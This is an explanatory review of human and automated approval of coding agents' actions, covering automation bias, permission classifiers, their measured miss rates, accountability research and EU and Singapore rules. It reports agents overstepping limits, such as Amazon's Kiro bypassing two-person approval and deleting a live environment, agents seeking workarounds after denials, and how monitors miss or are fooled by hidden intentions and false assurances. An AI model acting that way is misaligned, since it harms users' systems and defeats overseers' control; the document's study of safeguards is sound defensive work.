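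In Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, people who saw suggestions at once gained about 32 points when the AI was right and lost 41 when it was wrong, so a suggestion was worth showing if it had at least about a 56% chance of being right. When cognitive forcing made people think first, they gained about 27 points and lost 22, which lowers the threshold to about 45%. A suggestion with a 50% chance of being right would therefore do harm if shown at once, but could help with cognitive forcing. This assumes that people gain and lose as much on cases where the AI is uncertain as on others, which the experiment didn't test.

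Showing the AI's uncertainty is a weaker measure than withholding its advice. One version of the meal experiment displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, and people did no better with this than with an ordinary explanation.

A coding agent has to name an action to ask permission for it, but it can ask an open question instead. If it is unsure what to delete, it could list the four largest folders, with their contents and owners, and ask which ones the programmer no longer needs. The programmer then has to compare the folders, just as the pilots who drew their own routes around storms had to compare directions.

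This only works if the agent can tell when it is unsure. An agent that confidently mistakes a colleague's results for temporary files will make an ordinary proposal. A programmer who knows that the agent asks open questions when in doubt may then trust that proposal more. The interface must also make clear that it is withholding advice. Otherwise a missing warning could reassure people, as unmarked mammograms seem to have reassured radiologists. These ideas have not been tested on agents.

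### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

All these methods need a reviewer who can judge. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually erodes that ability ("oversight degrades the overseer"). People who delegate work get less practice in looking for evidence and doubting it. They also lose track of what the system is doing, so they are least prepared to step in when something unusual happens. This extends Bainbridge's argument about automation to people who approve an agent's actions.

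Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers may use people's approvals as a signal of good work when they train or evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce them, which makes careful review even less likely. This could happen without anyone intending it, but only if developers rely on approvals without checking them against a better measure of quality.

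The paper is an argument with no experiment of its own. Its evidence for declining ability comes largely from other kinds of AI use, including a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence doesn't show a lasting loss of the ability to review commands. The students in Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment are a partial counterexample, since they kept getting better at diagnosing faults even when an aid supplied the diagnosis. But they trained only briefly, and someone who works with an agent for years might lose more ability.

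One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan already under way. This difference makes the reviewer's task harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn it. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept another objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem, but reply that a clearer display helps only if the reviewer is alert and skilled enough to use it.

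Their proposals therefore cover the reviewer's working conditions as well as the screen:

- **Deliberate friction.** At important moments, the interface asks a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" or offers several options instead of one.
- **Breaks and rotation.** Reviewers take enforced breaks, and move between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.
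- **Practice without AI.** People regularly do the underlying work themselves, so that they can still recognise a bad result.
- **Separate roles and better incentives.** The reviewer isn't someone who gains from approval, and managers don't reward them for speed.

Some of these proposals conflict with each other. A new reviewer is fresher but may not know which folders belong to a colleague. Separating the roles removes the temptation to approve one's own project without checking, but also removes the person who knows best what the task permits. Practice without AI takes time from the work the agent was supposed to speed up, and practice at writing code may not help much with spotting a dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures but didn't test any combination on agents.

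An experiment could show which measures are worth the cost, but it would have to follow people over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use it. They split the total effect of assistance into two parts:

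total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change when people first receive assistance, and the habituation effect is the further change from having had it for a while. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have just lost the assistance and people who never had it.

Suppose researchers give four groups of programmers the same harmful commands after three months:

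| Group | Harmful commands caught |
|---|---|
| Has never worked with an agent and judges without one | 80% |
| Answers an agent's requests for the first time | 60% |
| Has answered an agent's requests for three months | 45% |
| Has answered them for three months, but now judges without the agent | 70% |

In this invented example, the immediate effect is a loss of 20 points, the habituation effect a further loss of 15, and the skilling effect a loss of 10. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, the skilling effect should be a loss, because their argument concerns what people can still do on their own. If researchers found such a loss, practice without AI would be a sensible remedy. If people did worse the longer they worked with the agent, but as well as ever once it was removed, then breaks, rotation or fewer requests would make more sense.

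## Replacing human approvals with automated checks

Training, breaks and second reviewers are meant to help people answer approval requests better. Some companies instead have software answer most of them. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which a classifier reviews proposed actions, the default for most Claude Code subscribers. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

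### The case for asking people less often

Anthropic compares auto mode with what users actually do, which is often to click through approval requests or turn them off. For users who had turned them off, almost any check is an improvement. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest allow rules, such as one that lets any Python program run.

OpenAI gives similar reasons for Auto-review, the comparable mode in its coding agent Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed Codex to run any command that begins with `python`. One user had given Codex standing permission to start another Codex session with no restrictions.

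In an interview with The Register, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, used experience with alarms to argue that human approval becomes less reliable over time. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* quotes his example of a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but stops after weeks of false ones. He calls this "normalization of deviance", meaning that shortcuts become normal practice when nothing bad seems to follow. He expects people who approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one.

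Brandwine still wants people involved, but Clubic reports that he considers it unfair to require them to make the same kind of decision repeatedly. Amazon relies more on fixed bans, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower rules generated for each task. Brandwine also says that agents denied permission tend to look for another way to reach the same goal, and that telling them the reason for the refusal works much better. The published accounts of the interview include no measurements for either claim.

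Amazon still uses human approval. In March 2026, after a series of outages, it began requiring a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted code changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. This is compatible with Brandwine's view, because one code change can result from hundreds of commands. But engineers can still miss an agent's mistakes. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that Amazon blamed one incident on an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

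### What an automated reviewer checks

In auto mode, Claude Code lets read-only actions and edits to project files go ahead without review. The classifier judges most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. Anthropic gives it more than 20 rules about what to block, such as irreversible deletions, sending private data outside the organisation, weakening security settings and skipping safeguards on shared systems. The classifier must also judge whether the user authorised the action. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it tries to delete branches on a shared server, the classifier should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

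The classifier's quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the actions the first one flags. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either tries something safer or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely but can't reach the network or change files elsewhere. The automated reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead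 of 720.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that Codex also ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. OpenAI measured this on requests that users had already approved, so the figure measures how often the reviewer agrees with people who may not have read the requests.

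### How much the classifiers catch

| What the companies tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: dangerous commands from the tester study | Blocked 937 of 1,053 (89%) |
| Anthropic, March 2026: real unwanted actions by agents | Missed 17% of 52 |
| Anthropic, March 2026: invented attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% of 1,000 |
| Anthropic, March 2026: ordinary actions | Wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 |
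| OpenAI: invented cases of overreach and similar mistakes | Denied 90.3% |

A program that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones in the first row, so the 0.4% matters as much as the 89%. The two figures come from different tests, and Anthropic changed the classifier between them.

The 17% is closer to everyday risk because it comes from real actions that agents at Anthropic had attempted. There were only 52 of these actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it later. People had caught some of these actions themselves, so the figure can't show whether the classifier would do better than they did. Anthropic says that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression".

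Used alone, the first stage of Anthropic's automated reviewer missed only 6.6% of the real unwanted actions, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. Developers of an automated reviewer have to choose a decision threshold, just as a human reviewer does, and Anthropic accepted more misses in order to interrupt work less often.

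Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, the classifier missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

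These sessions were not randomly assigned, and users may choose manual approval for riskier work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode whenever he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval is just as safe. However, Claude Code works about nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default, so auto mode sessions may contain more actions. In that case, the comparison understates auto mode's advantage.

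The rates of serious harm are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. If each mode had ten seriously harmful sessions, but the system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The grading model could also have made mistakes, and Anthropic gives no comparison with human graders.

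A test of hidden malicious instructions is even less informative about the classifier. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and all failed. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. Codex's reviewer had more room to help, and the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 19.03% to 5.83% with it in use. OpenAI has since released a newer version.

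### Does a person behind the classifier add protection?

A person might catch what the classifier misses. The tester study allows a rough check, because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed (six of 116). If they had been equally good at both, they would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, which is the positive covariance in the joint-failure formula. Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

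The 5% is based on six commands, and the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 5% and 15% if the 1,053 cases were independent, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few commands, the 116 misses might come from a handful that were hard to recognise.

The testers also didn't know the classifier's verdict. People who know a classifier has approved a command may check it less carefully, as radiologists seem to do with unmarked mammograms, and could catch even fewer than 5%.

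Showing people only the blocked commands has a different risk, because letting them overrule the classifier could undo most of its protection. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. A visible warning would probably make people more cautious than the testers were, but Anthropic doesn't rely on that for the most serious cases, such as sending secrets to an outside server. The classifier is meant never to approve these commands, and a user who wants to run one has to leave auto mode or run it themselves.

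The study gave people little chance to use their main advantage over the classifier, knowing what they want. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and the planted commands were supposed to be dangerous whatever the task. Users might catch more of the classifier's mistakes when a command's danger depends on what they intended.

### Missing intentions and shared blind spots

Those mistakes seem to be common. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user told the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. The user could immediately say whether they had meant to allow that, provided they read the approval request.

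A model may also make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by the same company as the agent. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that language models used as evaluators can favour outputs like their own. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, a model's errors overlapped more with another model's than with people's. Neither finding shows how often a permission classifier and an agent misjudge the same command.

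Trębacz and colleagues reply that giving the agent and the reviewer separate roles helps. Developers train the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a permission boundary as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. This separation should help when the agent is too eager, but it helps less if both models mistake a colleague's results for temporary files. OpenAI also warns that an agent that deliberately hides its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

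Automated reviewers may have their own form of automation bias. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models short pieces of C and C++ code, along with notes that appeared to come from an analysis program, and asked them to find security flaws. Some notes were false assurances that the code contained a safety check, and others were false alarms that a check was missing. The models could have disproved either kind by reading the code.

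One model found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes, but 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on sound functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because they led it to look for the check and find it. Across seven further models, false assurances again moved verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms did. The size of the effect varied, and the assurances did not mislead two of the four models tested first.

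This resembles the contrast between false and missing marks in medical imaging. An agent's statement that a folder "contains only temporary files" is also an assurance. Anthropic keeps such statements from its classifier, along with the output of the agent's tools, because including them made the classifier worse at catching overreach. OpenAI's reviewer receives both, which gives it more context but also more assurances that it might believe.

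Liu and Gao found that changing the instructions didn't reliably help. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant. The models were auditing code, so the experiment supports checking an agent's claims separately but doesn't show how much this would improve permission decisions.

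### Running the command before deciding

Hiding the agent's claims from the classifier doesn't help when the command itself doesn't show what it will do, as with `npm test`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that runs the command before judging it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command there with the network off, and records which files it changed, which protected files it read and what connections it attempted. A model then compares these effects with the user's task. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the saved copy.

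The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which the user asked the agent to run a tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
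| Caper's model without the record of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the record, the model could prevent much of the harm only by blocking most of the safe twins as well.

The auto mode figure doesn't apply directly to Claude Code's users, because the researchers ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent. They also built the test around the kind of hidden harm that Caper can detect. The gap was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks from another team, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks under Caper, 14.8% under auto mode and 19.7% with no reviewer.

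Caper switches off the network because restoring files can't take back a leaked password. A malicious program could still detect that it is running in a sandbox and wait, or spread the damage over several commands that each look harmless.

Undoing an agent's changes also depends on someone noticing the damage. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested the file system from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which lets the agent reverse its own changes. The agent did so in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but the other 36 (35.3%) ended in harm. The test left out the final human review that the file system's designers intended, which might have caught some of these cases.

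### Saving people for plans and irreversible steps

Companies can also ask people to approve fewer, larger decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code change. *Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes having a person decide whether to merge a change into the main code. The agent must not hold the credential for merging changes, or it could skip this approval. A person who reviews the finished code can judge it as a whole, but the review comes too late to prevent damage the agent did while working, such as deleting a database.

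Irreversible steps therefore still need a decision beforehand. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the customers Vorwerck interviewed set similar limits. Besides the engineer at Gusto, one at the self-driving company Nuro checks the agent's code reviews before colleagues receive them, and a manager at Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people.

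The earlier condition for when a check saves more time than it takes supports being this selective. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and a classifier blocks 89% of the harmful ones, about one in 9,000 of the remaining proposals is harmful. A 30-second human check that catches 80% of those harmful proposals then saves time only if a harmful action would destroy more than about 94 hours of work, compared with 10 hours without the classifier. Losing a customer database would destroy far more work than that, but a bad routine edit wouldn't. The 80% is generous, since the testers caught only 5% of the harmful actions the classifier missed.

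Someone or something still has to recognise which steps are irreversible. In one of Caper's test cases, the user asked the agent to update a database with the command `make migrate`, which also deleted three of the database's tables. Auto mode allowed the command, and so would a rule that sent only obviously destructive commands to a person. Caper blocked it because the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

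## Responsibility for an approved action

Suppose a programmer, rather than a classifier, had approved `make migrate`, and the command had deleted the same three tables. The log would record her name, the command and the time, but not whether she had opened the script. Anyone at the company could still find out who had let the deletion happen.

### Three functions of an approval

An approval step can prevent harm if the reviewer refuses harmful actions. It can record that someone with authority over the files or money involved consented to the action. It can also assign responsibility by attaching a name to the decision, so others know whom to question.

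A reviewer who clicks "yes" without reading the proposed action prevents no errors, but the click still creates a record that a named person approved the action. A company that mainly wants to show that a person agreed may therefore have little reason to check whether its reviewers catch errors.

The recorded consent may also be uninformed. The programmer agreed to run a command called `make migrate`, not to delete three tables.

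Consent alone can justify an approval request. Buying a $25 lounge pass does little damage, but the traveller should decide whether to spend the money. Conversely, a sandbox that makes deletion impossible prevents harm without requiring anyone's approval.

### Does accountability make people check?

Assigning responsibility also helps to prevent harm if people check more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid. They told some students that they would be held accountable, and varied which part of the students' performance this covered.

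Students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for response speed or for keeping the aircraft symbol on its target. This makes sense because a student who expects questions about speed has a reason to follow the aid at once. Similarly, a manager who praises programmers for finishing quickly may discourage them from reading an agent's requests, even if company policy makes them responsible for every approval.

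The result was weaker with professionals. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation. Telling people they are responsible is not the same as making them feel responsible. The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking only when they looked back through the data. Pilots who had checked carefully might have described themselves as accountable for that reason, or conscientious pilots might both feel accountable and check more.

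The students' result may not carry over to someone who answers dozens of requests a day. The students worked through one short session and expected to account for it soon, whereas a programmer who approves a harmful command may not hear about it for months, if ever. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, says it is unclear whether the older findings apply to today's technology. Accountability also depends on people feeling responsible, and AI may weaken that feeling. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, discusses research on how AI affects people's sense of agency and responsibility.

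Accountability also slows people down. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* describes an experiment in which 40 people coordinated with an AI agent on a resource management task. The half who expected to justify their strategy shared more with the agent but took longer. Many people who answer dozens of requests a day would probably stop taking that extra time after a week without problems.

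Reviewers can also avoid blame without judging actions any better. If a company punishes only harmful approvals, its reviewers can protect themselves by rejecting more actions, both harmful and useful. This lowers their false approval rate but also reduces the amount of useful work that gets done.

Holding people accountable for how they decided on a few serious actions therefore seems more promising than holding them accountable for the outcome of every request. The experiments support the part about accuracy, but nobody appears to have tested the rest on people who approve an agent's actions all day.

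### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

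Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers (the organisations that use the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on these rules, argues that of the three, overseers most often lack authority. If a manager reviews every override as an exception, the overseer isn't really free to overrule the system.

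The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that two people must verify the match before the deployer acts on it. Article 14 requires them to do so separately, although EU or national law can lift the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Both people still start from the machine's match, and the second may know the first's verdict even if they verify it separately.

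None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, left the wording of Article 14 alone but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
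| Systems built into products that EU safety law regulates | 2 August 2028 |

The general date had been 2 August 2026. For systems built into products, the European Commission can also limit the oversight requirements where other EU law already gives at least equal protection.

Whether Article 14 covers an agent depends on how the agent is used. It normally covers an agent that ranks job applicants, but not a coding agent that asks to delete `build-cache`. Companies that use coding agents still have a weaker duty, because the Act requires providers and deployers of any AI system to support their staff's AI literacy. Under the Omnibus, they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

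Requiring awareness is also only a modest safeguard, since training about automation bias only partly protected Skitka's students. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also notes that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. An inspector can confirm that a manual warns about over-reliance, but would need a test with planted errors to find out whether the warning works.

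### When a person's involvement counts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies, and the Omnibus doesn't change it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Exceptions include explicit consent, but a person who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

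Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision can still be "solely" automated even if an employee clicks to approve it. Human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. Adding a person at the end therefore doesn't always take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

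If a recruiter approves an agent's rejection of 200 applicants in ten minutes, or three seconds each, the company would struggle to argue that the recruiter considered the relevant data. A recruiter who read every application and agreed with the agent 200 times would be in a much stronger position, although the list of decisions would look the same. Evidence of how the person reached the decisions matters more here than the approvals themselves.

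### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), tells organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints. These include high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its area of work. Users can add their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount.

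IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk, and suggests requiring a written justification before someone approves or rejects a high-risk action. If reviewers can't be reached, the system should deny the action by default. These recommendations fit the evidence fairly well, particularly the advice to reserve people's attention for serious decisions.

One of IMDA's examples shows how hard it is to write a good request. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, explains complex commands in plain language. Its explanation of a database backup says that the original database won't change and calls the command "a read-only operation". This is true of the database, but the command also writes a full copy of the data to another folder. A reviewer worried about leaks would need to think about who can open that folder.

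IMDA also advises organisations to audit their reviewers. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Both can justify a closer look, but a low override rate may also mean that few proposals were harmful, and a manager who demands a higher rate will get needless denials. IMDA also suggests looking for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ from the norm, but if most reviewers approve everything without reading it, this check will flag the careful ones.

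The framework is voluntary. In May 2026 a member of parliament, Sylvia Lim, asked what would lead the government to turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), replied that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and that it would keep monitoring how they use agents, but it did not say what would lead to enforceable standards.

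### Rules that ask too much of people

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. He argues that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research shows people generally can't do reliably. In his view, the policies still make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt, and they let agencies and vendors avoid blame by pointing to the person in charge of oversight.

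How well people review actions varies a great deal with the task and with what the request shows. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which gives the argument some support, but people asked to approve each action in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of overreach. It is therefore too sweeping to say that people can't do this. Much of Green's criticism would not apply to a rule that required conditions in which reviewers do well.

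Green's proposed remedy doesn't depend on the sweeping version of the claim. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan. A company could apply the same standard to an AI agent by measuring its reviewers' false approval rate before counting their approvals as a safeguard.

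In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room suggested that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had signaled it to close. The valve was stuck open, and the operators made the accident worse partly because they misunderstood what was happening. Many accounts blame them. A programmer who reads in an agent's log that a backup succeeded may be in a similar position if the agent recorded the attempt and never checked the result.

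### An outage at Amazon

Well-documented cases in which a person clearly saw and approved an agent's harmful action are hard to find. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and noted that incident reports rarely record details such as approval requirements consistently. We often can't tell from such reports whether someone approved the action, let alone what the approval request showed.

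In December 2025, an Amazon engineer assigned the company's coding agent, Kiro, to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed two people's approval, but Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access and bypassed that step. It decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

Amazon publicly blamed user error, specifically the engineer's overly broad permissions, rather than the AI. This is partly fair, since narrower access would have stopped the agent. But it also blames a person for a deletion that nobody had a chance to refuse. Wang and colleagues write that the agent inherited the engineer's place in the approval process as well as a set of permissions. The two-person rule couldn't prevent the harm, and it recorded no consent to the deletion.

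### Why a named approver still matters

Defenders of approvals can reply that naming the person who approves an action is useful even if that person misses many mistakes, partly because it deters deliberate misuse. An employee who wants an agent to copy a competitor's files knows what the command will do, so it doesn't matter how good he is at spotting danger. If he has to approve the command in his own name, he can't easily claim later that the agent acted alone. This is a good argument for recording approvals, but deterrence does much less to stop a programmer from approving the deletion of a folder he honestly believes is disposable.

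The other reason is that the people an action affects need someone who can answer for it. A rejected job applicant can't usefully question an agent or take it to court, but a named recruiter can explain the decision and perhaps reverse it. If no one is named, the employer may blame the software company, which may blame the employer in turn. Naming the recruiter helps the applicant only if the recruiter knows the reasons for the decision and has the power to change it.

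Green and Elish's objections are strongest when the approver is the only person held responsible. Companies can avoid this by dividing responsibility among several people. IMDA gives separate duties to leaders, product teams, security teams and users, and says that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do. In its example from the accounting firm PwC, the people who use an agent's draft reports check and approve them, while the project owner is accountable for ensuring suitable human oversight.

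In the `make migrate` case, this would mean asking the programmer why she didn't open the script, if she had time to and knew that migrations can delete data. Whoever let the agent delete tables in a live database would also have to answer for that decision, as would whoever designed a request that showed only two words.
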